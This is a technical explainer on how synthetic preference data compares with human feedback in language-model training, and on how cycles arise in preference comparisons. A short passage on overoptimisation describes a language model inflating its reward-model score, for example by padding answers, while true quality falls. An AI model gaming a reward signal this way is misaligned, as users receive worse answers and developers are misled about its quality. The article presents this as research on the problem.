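# Whether synthetic preference data reflects real human feedback, including intransitive preferences

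## Preference data in AI training and the ways it is simulated

Preference data consists of judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Each judgment is called a preference comparison, and a person who makes one is called an annotator. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots, use these comparisons to train the models to give answers people want. In much of the research on preference data, the comparisons come from another language model, a formula or a pattern the researchers designed, rather than from annotators. Such comparisons are called synthetic preference data.

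Comparisons are useful when nobody can define a good answer in advance. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish side by side, each from a different chatbot. No test settles which poem is better, but a reader can pick one far more easily than they could write a good poem. The judgment is only relative, so an annotator may choose a wrong answer because the other is worse.

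### Collecting comparisons from people

The standard way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, and trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate answers they had written. It then collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the format yields many labels for little reading.

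The format also determines which preferences can appear in the data. An annotator who ranks the answers in a single list cannot express a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Preference data also depends on the instructions labelers receive. OpenAI prioritized helpfulness when collecting training data, but asked contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

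Other developers ask for one pair at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method, describes an early interface at the AI company Anthropic in which annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale. The scale had no midpoint, so annotators could not declare a tie, and the developers then reduced each mark to A or B. The public comparison site Arena does allow ties. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large open dataset of human comparisons, three to five annotators independently judged each pair, which makes their disagreements visible. Each prompt has only two answers, however, so the dataset cannot show a preference cycle, which needs at least three.

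### From comparisons to scores

A developer cannot ask an annotator about every answer a model might produce. The next step is therefore to fit a reward model, a model trained on comparisons to give each answer a single score. Nearly all reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between two scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

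P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answer A has a score of 2, answer B a score of 1 and answer C a score of 0, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers A to B, the same chance that they prefer B to C, and an 88% chance that they prefer A to C. These chances depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 to all three scores would not change them. Because the scores put the answers in a single order, preferences under this model are transitive, meaning that if A is more likely than not to beat B, and B to beat C, then A is more likely than not to beat C.

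To fit the formula, the developer starts with the comparisons and looks for scores that make them probable. For each comparison, the training procedure computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A over B and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all comparisons. The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a number, so it can score answers that no annotator has read.

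### Training against the scores, and overoptimisation

In the last stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Ouyang and colleagues did this on about 31,000 further prompts, for which nobody supplied labels. They also subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a prompt x and an answer y, the quantity to maximise is

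r(x, y) − β · log(p(y given x) / p₀(y given x))

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is 2.3β. There is also a cheaper method, called best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model as it is. The model writes n answers and the user receives the one with the highest score.

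Both methods optimise against the reward model, which only approximates what people want. Suppose the longer answers in the training comparisons were usually the more thorough ones. The reward model may then reward length itself, and a language model trained against it can raise its score by padding its answers. Overoptimisation means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while true quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) presents it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes the usual pattern, in which true quality improves with the score at first and then often falls as the score keeps rising.

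### Why researchers replace the annotator

To find the point where true quality starts to fall, a researcher has to measure it repeatedly during training. With people, each measurement requires new comparisons of new answers, and Gao and colleagues gave the expense of collecting them as the reason nobody had measured the effect carefully. Small differences in quality add to the expense, because it takes many labels to tell a 52% preference from a 50% one.

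Human preference data is slow and expensive to collect. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000 and taking about six weeks, with much of the early batches thrown away. He also notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. Many teams without a large budget therefore use AI feedback. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that labelling 1,000 outputs with language models costs $6, a fiftieth of the cost of human annotation.

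The third motive for simulating preferences is that the researcher knows the right answer and can check whether a method found it. The same check isn't possible with human annotators, because an annotator's true score for a poem can't be observed.

### Four things called synthetic

Researchers use the word "synthetic" for at least four kinds of label, which stand at very different distances from any person.

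#### Labels from a language-model judge

A language-model judge is a language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. *RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Researchers sample two answers to each unlabeled prompt from one model or two, have a strong off-the-shelf model choose the better answer, and train a reward model on these choices as if a person had made them.

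The best-known dataset of this kind is UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (*UltraFeedback*, 2023) built it because human comparisons were too expensive to collect at scale for open research. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, from GPT-4 to small open models, and collected one answer from each. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on four aspects: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. It was given all four answers to a prompt at once, with a written description of each score, and had to give a reason for each score it assigned. The dataset yields 340,025 pairs.

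GPT-4 scored the answers in UltraFeedback, and researchers have turned those scores into comparisons in different ways. In the common "binarized" version, as *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes it, the answer with the highest overall score becomes the chosen one and a random pick from the other three becomes the rejected one. Shen and colleagues paired the best answer with the worst, and kept the pair only if the scores differed by at least 1.5. For its own experiments, *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* discards GPT-4's preferences and relabels the pairs with PairRM, a separate model that reads two answers together and predicts the better one. Models reported as trained on UltraFeedback may therefore have been trained on different preferences.

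Shen and colleagues propose a variant, RMBoost, that leaves out the judging step. A language model writes one answer, the procedure picks a label ("more preferred" or "less preferred"), and the model then writes a second answer to fit that label. The label's accuracy therefore depends on how well the model can make an answer better or worse on request.

#### Labels from a gold reward model

A gold reward model is a fixed reward model that an experiment treats as if it were the true human preference. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score. Because the gold model can score any number of answers, they could plot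 the full rise and fall in quality.

The gold model is usually made the larger of the two because human preferences are presumably more complicated than anything a reward model can capture, and the difference in size simulates that gap. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) gives the same reason for building its simulated annotator on Google's Gemini Pro and its learner on the much smaller Gemini Nano. The paper uses this set-up to compare ways of choosing which pairs to show annotators.

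The two experiments convert scores into labels differently. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. Dwaracherla and colleagues drew each label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability. For two answers one point apart, the first method marks the higher-scoring answer as preferred every time, and the second does so 73% of the time. Both gold models were fitted to human comparisons, so they reflect real annotators' preferences, but only as far as a single score per answer can represent them.

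#### Labels from a scripted labeller

A scripted labeller is a program that labels comparisons using a task's known reward function. It comes from research on simulated robots and games, where the task's designer has already written a formula for success. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that uses scripted labellers on tasks such as walking and pressing a button with a robot arm. The labeller receives two short clips of behaviour, adds up the reward in each, and prefers the clip with the higher total. The learning algorithm is given only the preferences. After training, the researchers measure how much of the true reward the robot collects, which they could not do if the target were a person's unspoken wishes.

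Lee and colleagues considered a perfect labeller unrealistic, so they also simulated imperfect ones. One reverses 10% of its labels, another gives more weight to the end of a clip, as a forgetful viewer might, and a third draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula. They chose each fault by hand and applied one at a time, and they acknowledge that no single fault may match real human behaviour exactly.

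Language-model research can also use programs to generate preference labels. For example, if a prompt requires every sentence to begin with the letter g, a short program can check which of two poems complies, so no one has to be paid to label them.

#### Patterns built by hand to contain cycles

Gold reward models and scripted labellers both derive their labels from a score, so the preferences behind those labels cannot contain a cycle. Researchers who want to test a method on cyclic preferences have to add the cycles themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with UltraFeedback in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed them in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*.

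UltraFeedback's four aspects make it easy to construct intransitive preferences. Suppose answer A beats B on instruction-following, B beats C on honesty, and C beats A on truthfulness. Letting a different aspect decide each pair creates a cycle, even though GPT-4's scores on any one aspect are transitive. Huang and colleagues also built a harder version with a fourth answer that beats all three in the cycle. Here too, the designer knows the right answer and can check whether a model reproduces the cycle. GPT-4 supplied the scores and the designer chose which aspect decides each pair, so no annotator expressed these cyclic preferences.

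### Agreement and structure

Any of these substitutes can be judged by how often its labels agree with a person's on the same pair of answers, and by whether they have the same structure of noise, disagreement and cycles as people's labels. Noise means that one person may answer the same question differently on another day, and disagreement means that different people may answer it differently.

Simulated preference data can match the majority of annotators while misrepresenting the structure of their preferences. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer A and a language-model judge picks A every time, the judge agrees with the majority on that pair, but its labels give no information for training about the 30 who disagreed.

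What a reward model can learn depends on whether a cycle in the preference data is real or comes from annotator error. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 80% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are equal. These scores predict 50% for every pair, and collecting more comparisons will not improve them. If the same cycle appeared only because a few annotators made mistakes in a small sample, it would disappear with more comparisons, and the scores would settle into the right order.

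## What transitive preferences are and how cycles arise

Preferences are transitive if they fit a single ranking of the answers. Ties aside, preferences among three answers fail to fit one only when they form a cycle. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that when someone has compared every pair, any longer cycle contains three answers that form a cycle by themselves. Researchers can therefore look for cycles three answers at a time.

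Answers to the same comparison vary, so definitions of transitivity for preference data use probabilities. The probability that A beats B can mean how often one person would choose A if asked many times, or the share of a group that chooses A. The same definitions apply to both, but cycles have different causes in each.

### Weak, moderate and strong transitivity

Suppose A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time. Psychologists and economists use three standards for what should follow:

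- Weak stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least half the time.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as the smaller of the other two probabilities.
- Strong stochastic transitivity: A beats C at least as often as the larger of the other two.

Preferences that meet the strong standard also meet the moderate one, which in turn implies the weak one. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that the weak and moderate standards are too loose to allow meaningful estimates of the probabilities from noisy comparisons.

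The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong standard. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A's score is at least as high as B's, and B's is at least as high as C's. The gap between A's score and C's is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as wide as either. A wider gap means the higher-scored option is more likely to win, so A must beat C at least as often as A beats B and as often as B beats C.

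The Bradley-Terry model also predicts an exact win rate for A over C. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. Multiplying them gives odds of 2.25 to 1 for A over C, or a win rate of about 69%. The table shows what other win rates for A over C would violate.

| A beats C | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | holds | holds | holds | holds |
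| 65% | holds | holds | holds | fails |
| 55% | holds | fails | fails | fails |
| 40% | fails | fails | fails | fails |

If A is chosen over C 65% of the time, a single score per answer could still explain the choices, but only with a different curve for converting score differences to probabilities. At 55%, A is still the favourite, but by a smaller margin than A has over B or B has over C. Only the 40% rate produces a cycle, because C is then usually chosen over A.

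Choices can meet the moderate standard but fail the strong one when the two links differ in strength. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks 61% of the time. The last figure meets the moderate standard because it is above 58%, but fails the strong one because it is below 84%. Given the first two figures, Bradley-Terry would predict 88% for the last pair.

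Such a shortfall may arise because some pairs are harder to compare than others. Two laptops that differ only in colour are easier to choose between than two with different operating systems, speeds and storage. A hard comparison moves the probability of choosing either laptop toward 50%, even if one is clearly better for the buyer. The moderate and weak standards allow for this, but the strong standard does not.

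### When scores can reproduce the probabilities

The multiplication of odds leads to an exact test of whether Bradley-Terry scores can fit a set of preferences. Write L(A, B) for the log-odds of A over B, the logarithm of P / (1 − P), where P is the probability that A beats B. Under Bradley-Terry, L(A, B) is simply r(A) − r(B). Adding the log-odds around a loop from A to B to C and back to A gives

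L(A, B) + L(B, C) + L(C, A) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

because every score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The converse also holds. If the log-odds around every loop sum to zero, give C a score of 0 and give each other answer the sum of the log-odds along any path from it to C. The zero sums guarantee that all paths give the same score. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, states the result as a cycle condition: a score reproduces the choice probabilities if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop.

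*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares the condition to one in an exchange market. A set of prices consistent with the exchange rates exists exactly when no trader can swap goods around a loop and end up with more than they started with.

In the worked example, the loop sum is 0 when A beats C 69% of the time, 0.19 at 65%, 0.61 at 55% and 1.22 at 40%. When a judge answers each pair once, independently, the sum also determines which direction of cycle is more common. At 55%, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A occurs 16.2% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.45), and the reverse cycle occurs 8.8% of the time. The ratio is 1.84, the exponential of 0.61. A judge who follows Bradley-Terry exactly still produces cycles by chance, but equally often in both directions.

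Checking triples is enough only if the data covers every pair. Jiang and colleagues give an example of six items in which every fully compared triple passes the test, but the loop through all six fails.

### When scores can reproduce only the winners

A developer might ask only for scores that rank the winner of each pair above the loser, whatever probabilities they imply. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that such scores exist exactly when there are no majority cycles. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) gives the standard construction, which scores each answer by the number of others it beats. If A beats B and C, and B beats C, the scores are 2, 1 and 0. The 65% and 55% cases above both meet this weaker requirement.

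Training a reward model fits the probabilities instead of searching for such scores, and the result can get a winner wrong even when there is no cycle. In an example from Xing, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. These scores rank B first and imply that A beats B only 47% of the time.

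This happens because Bradley-Terry ranks answers by total wins when every pair has the same number of comparisons. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 120 and B wins 128, because B wins so heavily against C. More data would not help. Xing attributes such figures to limited attention, because annotators may easily see what is wrong with C when it is next to B but miss it when C is next to A.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, found the same failure in Elo ratings, which rank chess players with the same formula. If A beats both B and C with probability p, and B beats C with probability q, then B has the most expected wins, and so the highest fitted score, whenever q is greater than 3p − 1. For p = 60%, q must exceed 80%.

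*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyses a survey that contains a mild case. The survey asked 303 students in Vienna which university they would rather attend in each pairing of six foreign universities. St. Gallen beat Barcelona by 144 to 134 and Milan by 140 to 135, and the remaining students had no preference. The fitted scores nevertheless put Barcelona (0.333) just above St. Gallen (0.325). They come from Thurstone's model, which, like Bradley-Terry, depends only on score differences, but uses a normal distribution in place of the Bradley-Terry curve. Margins this small could easily be due to chance.

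### Splitting log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part

When the cycle condition fails, scores can still account for some of the log-odds. Jiang and colleagues showed how to split any set of log-odds into a score part and a cyclic part. The score part is the set of score differences closest to the log-odds by least squares. The cyclic part is the remainder, and scores can't represent any of it.

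With three answers and equal numbers of comparisons, the cyclic part for each pair is the loop sum divided by three. In the 55% case, the loop sum is 0.61, so the cyclic part is 0.20. Subtracting it from each log-odds in the loop leaves 0.20 for A over B, 0.20 for B over C and 0.40 for A over C, which scores of 0.40, 0.20 and 0 for A, B and C reproduce exactly. These scores predict 55%, 55% and 60%, whereas the real figures are 60%, 60% and 55%.

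The squares of the two parts add up to the squares of the original log-odds, so the cyclic part can be stated as a share of the total. It is 2% when A beats C 65% of the time, 34% when A wins 55% of the time and 100% when A wins 40% of the time. A still beats C in the first two cases, so preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. The cyclic part can also be concentrated among answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues imagine diners who cannot agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer any of the luxuries to any of the fast foods. The order is therefore reliable between the two groups but not within them.

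Xing measured the cyclic share in votes from Arena, which compares language models. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes and kept the largest connected group of models, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Sampling noise alone always creates some cyclic share, so Xing also simulated the votes 2,000 times from fitted Bradley-Terry scores. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, and only 5% of simulations exceeded 3.5%.

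This is good evidence that a single score per model did not generate the votes, although the misfit is small and the evidence weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Because the votes pool many people and many prompts, they are not evidence that any individual voter has cyclic preferences.

### Cycles from random error

The simplest source of cycles is a judge with transitive preferences who makes mistakes. Suppose the judge ranks A above B above C and gives the wrong answer to each of the three comparisons independently with probability e. There are eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are cycles:

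- A beats B, B beats C, C beats A. The judge gets only the comparison of A with C wrong. The probability is e(1 − e)².
- B beats A, C beats B, A beats C. The judge gets the other two comparisons wrong. The probability is e²(1 − e).

The sum is e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)((1 − e) + e) = e(1 − e).

The chance of a cycle is 9% at e = 0.1 and 25% at e = 0.5, where the labeller guesses at random. The 25% matches Amidei's count that six of the eight patterns are transitive. The robot benchmark by Lee and colleagues includes a simulated labeller that reverses 10% of its labels. This labeller would produce cycles in about 9% of triples, even though all its labels come from a single reward function.

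This judge also doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry model. With e = 0.1, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C 90% of the time each, but under Bradley-Terry the first two rates imply that A would beat C 99% of the time. The cyclic share is 11%, even though the judge has no intransitive preferences.

The chance rate depends on whether judges may declare ties and on how many answers they compare. With ties allowed, there are 27 possible patterns for three answers, and Amidei counts 13 as transitive, so a judge who guesses among win, loss and tie is inconsistent 52% of the time. With four answers per prompt and e = 0.1, the chance of at least one cycle is 25%, compared with 9% for three answers, and a guessing judge produces one 62.5% of the time. Cycle rates from studies with different numbers of answers are not comparable without adjusting for this difference.

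The share of triples that form cycles also has a maximum. With five answers it is half, and as the number of answers grows it falls toward a quarter, which is what guessing produces. In a large set, a cycle rate of 9% is therefore more than a third of the maximum. In 1940, Kendall and Smith introduced a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

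Some researchers treat nearly all cycles as error. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) remove a language-model judge's comparisons that conflict with an estimated overall ranking, then use the remaining labels for training. This is sensible if the judge's labels follow one ranking with occasional errors, but if a cycle has another source, the method removes real preferences.

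### Cycles from several criteria

An annotator can produce a cycle without making any mistake. Suppose answers are rated from 1 to 3 on accuracy and readability. A scores 3 on accuracy and 1 on readability, B scores 2 on both, and C scores 1 on accuracy and 3 on readability. The annotator chooses the more accurate answer unless the other is at least two points more readable. The annotator therefore prefers A to B and B to C for accuracy, but C to A for readability, and would make the same choices if asked again.

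The cycle arises because the annotator ignores readability in two of the pairs but lets it decide the third. An annotator who used the same two criteria but always weighted accuracy 0.7 and readability 0.3 would in effect be scoring the answers, at 2.4 for A, 2.0 for B and 1.6 for C, and could not produce a cycle. Choosing whichever answer wins on more criteria can also produce cycles, because it ignores the size of each win. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that this rule can generate large cycles with only three criteria.

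Amidei doesn't consider such a cycle inconsistent. He recommends transitivity as a check on annotators who judge one narrow quality, such as grammar, but considers it less suitable when they judge a broad one, such as overall quality, because they may attend to different things in different pairs. Annotators who produce preference data for language models usually make broad judgments. Psychologists have run experiments on individual choice to test whether people switch criteria in a stable way.

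### Cycles from majorities

A group can have a cycle when none of its members does. Take three voters with these rankings:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so the group's preferences form a cycle, with a two-to-one majority on each pair. The log-odds are equal around the cycle, so they have no transitive component. How often such cycles occur in larger groups can be studied with theorems and with data on real votes.

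Preference datasets often use a different annotator for each pair, so three labels can form a cycle even when every annotator's preferences are transitive and reported correctly. This happens if one annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A.

Pooling people's preferences can also cause milder violations of transitivity. Si shows that the snack figures fit a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking and finds no comparison hard. In this population, 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then Fruit Snacks; 23% rank Fruit Snacks, KitKat, M&M's; 16% rank Fruit Snacks, M&M's, KitKat; and 3% rank KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's. Si found that differences between people explained the failures of strong transitivity well in both the snack data and a set of judgments about image similarity.

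Differences between people cannot explain every inconsistency in a group's preferences, however. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, at least 80% must hold both preferences. If each person's preferences are transitive, at least 80% must therefore prefer A to C. If only 60% did, there would have to be another explanation, such as a pair that is hard to compare.

*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for leaderboards of AI agents. Giving each agent a single score ranks the agents in one order, but the voters' preferences as a group may not follow any such order.

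### Telling the sources apart

Error and disagreement can both create cycles, so cycles in preference data are not enough on their own to show that anyone has intransitive preferences. The cycle rate has to be compared with the rate expected by chance, which depends on an error rate that must be estimated separately, usually by asking the same annotators the same questions again.

Repeating each question also reduces the error. If a judge with a 10% error rate answers each question three times and the majority answer counts, the error rate falls to 2.8% and the cycle rate to 2.7%. With five answers, both fall below 1%. This works only if the mistakes are independent, since an annotator may misread an answer the same way each time. Repetition also doesn't remove cycles that come from switching criteria. A majority cycle among transitive voters disappears when the researcher analyses each voter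 separately. If the data has only one label per pair and no record of who gave it, researchers can neither compare repeated answers nor analyse voters separately.

The conclusion of a statistical test can also depend on which hypothesis it starts from. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that preferences are intransitive and accepts transitivity only if the data rules that out. On the same small sample, a test that starts from transitivity could reach a different conclusion because there is too little evidence to reject it.

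The absence of cycles also doesn't show that a judge has stable preferences. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that draws a random ranking each time and answers every comparison according to it. Each set of answers is free of cycles but unrelated to the previous set.

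## Whether individual people have intransitive preferences

Research on preference data for language models often cites a single experiment as proof that human preferences contain cycles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky had students choose repeatedly between gambles, and several chose in cycles. Psychologists and economists still disagree about whether those students had intransitive preferences or only inconsistent ones.

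### Tversky's gambles

Tversky started by imagining an employer who values intelligence far above experience but knows that IQ scores are imprecise. If two applicants' scores differ by more than three points, the employer hires the one with the higher score, and otherwise the more experienced one. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. It can produce a cycle in the same way as when the annotator lets readability override accuracy only if the gap is large.

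He then designed five gambles on which people might apply such a rule. Each paid one prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning as the black part of a disc, so small differences in chance were hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to ignore the chances when comparing neighbouring gambles such as a and b, and to choose the one with the larger prize. The difference in chance between a and e is easy to see, so he expected the same people to choose e over a.

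He screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who leaned toward this pattern. They returned once a week for five weeks and chose between each pair of gambles 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember earlier choices. After each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violation was significant for five of them by his statistical test. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but a over e only 15%. Another described following almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their own preferences were transitive.

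Tversky wrote that he was testing whether he could produce reliably intransitive preferences, not whether human preferences are transitive in general. His results also depended on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 showed the cyclic pattern on the original gambles, compared with six when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning and eight when he cut the gaps between prizes from 25 cents to 10.

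### A ranking that changes from day to day

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that Tversky's data does not show intransitive preferences. They imagine a student who keeps offering his advisor a choice of two places to meet. Two thirds of the time she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center. She always picks the place nearer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she has a different transitive ranking each day. Together, her choices form a cycle, as the votes of three people with different rankings can.

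Changing rankings can explain only some cycles, just as differences between people can explain only some of the inconsistencies in a group. If P(A, B) is the share of the time a person chooses A over B, changing transitive rankings must satisfy

P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

This condition is the triangle inequality. The advisor's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, exactly the limit. If she had chosen each place over the next one 70% of the time, no mix of transitive rankings could have produced her choices.

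Tversky's participant who chose a over e 15% of the time also chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60%. By the triangle inequality, this person should have chosen a over e at least 30% of the time, or six times out of 20, but did so three times. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together and found that six of the eight participants violated them, but only one did so significantly. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected an error in Tversky's own test, after which only one participant significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity.

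The same approach explained most other evidence. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 sets of group data and found significant violations in four, about as many as a 5% false-positive rate would produce. They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened students. The students chose among his gambles with modern prizes, gambles with equal average payouts, and gambles for goods such as movie rentals. Only one student violated the limits significantly, on both sets of cash gambles but not on the gambles for goods. In simulations, their test detected 77% of randomly chosen violations, though small ones would be harder to detect.

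They also warn against measuring intransitivity by counting cycles, because one reversed preference can produce a high count. In a ranking of 102 items, reversing the preference between two items that are two places apart creates one cycle, but reversing the preference between the top and bottom items creates 100.

Later analyses have found more evidence against transitivity in the same kind of data. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that used Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight participants, and against the triangle inequality for three. In later experiments with the same lotteries, each condition failed for between a fifth and a quarter of participants. Ranyard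 and colleagues also note that a transitive model and an intransitive model both fit well for five of the six participants whose choices had looked cyclic. Twenty choices per pair seem too few to distinguish the two models.

### Lotteries built to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, suspected that researchers rarely found cycles because they had no theory to tell them which gambles to use. They started from a mathematical curiosity, that three independent lotteries can each be likely to pay more than the next in a circle. In one of their sets, each lottery has three equally likely prizes:

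- X pays £15, £15 or £3.
- Y pays £10 whatever happens.
- Z pays £27, £5 or £5.

Lottery X pays more than lottery Y two thirds of the time, Y pays more than lottery Z two thirds of the time, and Z pays more than X five ninths of the time. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

One hundred students at the University of Warwick made all three choices in 11 such sets, then made them again after ranking the lotteries. On the set above, 59% chose in a cycle the first time and 60% the second, and 26% chose in the same cycle both times. In the other ten sets, the cycle rate ranged from 4% to 35%.

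Butler and Pogrebna compared these rates with the highest rates of cycles that transitive preferences could produce. By their calculation, a fixed ranking with random errors produces cycles at most 25% of the time, and a ranking that changes between choices does so at most 30% of the time. The 60% rate is well above both, but the 25% limit does not hold if some pairs are much harder to choose between than others. Someone who always chooses A over B and B over C correctly, but guesses between A and C, produces a cycle half the time.

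### Separating error from preference by asking twice

Birnbaum, a psychologist, argues that choice rates alone cannot show whether a person's preferences are transitive. Someone who always ranks X above Y above Z can still break the triangle inequality by making errors. If they err on 10% of choices between X and Y or Y and Z, and on 30% of choices between X and Z, then 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is above the limit of 1. Conversely, someone whose preferences are usually cyclic can pass every test above. If their preferences form a cycle a third of the time, the reverse cycle another third, and the ranking X, Y, Z the rest of the time, they choose X over Y, Y over Z and X over Z two thirds of the time each.

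His alternative, the true-and-error model, uses the fact that people sometimes answer the same question differently. The researcher asks each question twice in a short session and assumes that the person's true preference stays the same throughout. Any reversal must then be an error. If the error rate on a question is e, the two answers differ when the person makes an error on one occasion but not the other, which has probability

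2e(1 − e)

If 18% of answers reverse, the error rate is 10%. The researcher can then work out how many people truly prefer each option. If a share p truly prefers X to Y, the share who choose X both times is

p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

If e = 0.1 and 57% choose X both times, then p is 70%. The calculation doesn't assume preferences are transitive or intransitive, and each question can have its own error rate.

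Repeating the choices makes it easier to tell true cycles from accidental ones. If the error rate is 10% on every pair, a person with a transitive ranking produces a cycle 9% of the time, but produces the same cycle twice less than 1% of the time. A person whose true preferences form that cycle produces it both times 53% of the time. For each set of three lotteries, the model estimates three error rates and the share of people with each of the eight possible preference patterns, two of which are cycles. To test transitivity, the researcher sets the shares for both cycles to zero and checks how much worse the model fits.

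Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, found convincing evidence of a cycle in three of the 11 sets, with estimated shares of 51%, 34% and 38% of participants. The average share over all 11 sets was 18%. In this cycle, people preferred Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z, the reverse of what the lotteries were meant to produce. Birnbaum considers this more consistent with regret, in which missing a much larger prize matters more than its size alone would suggest.

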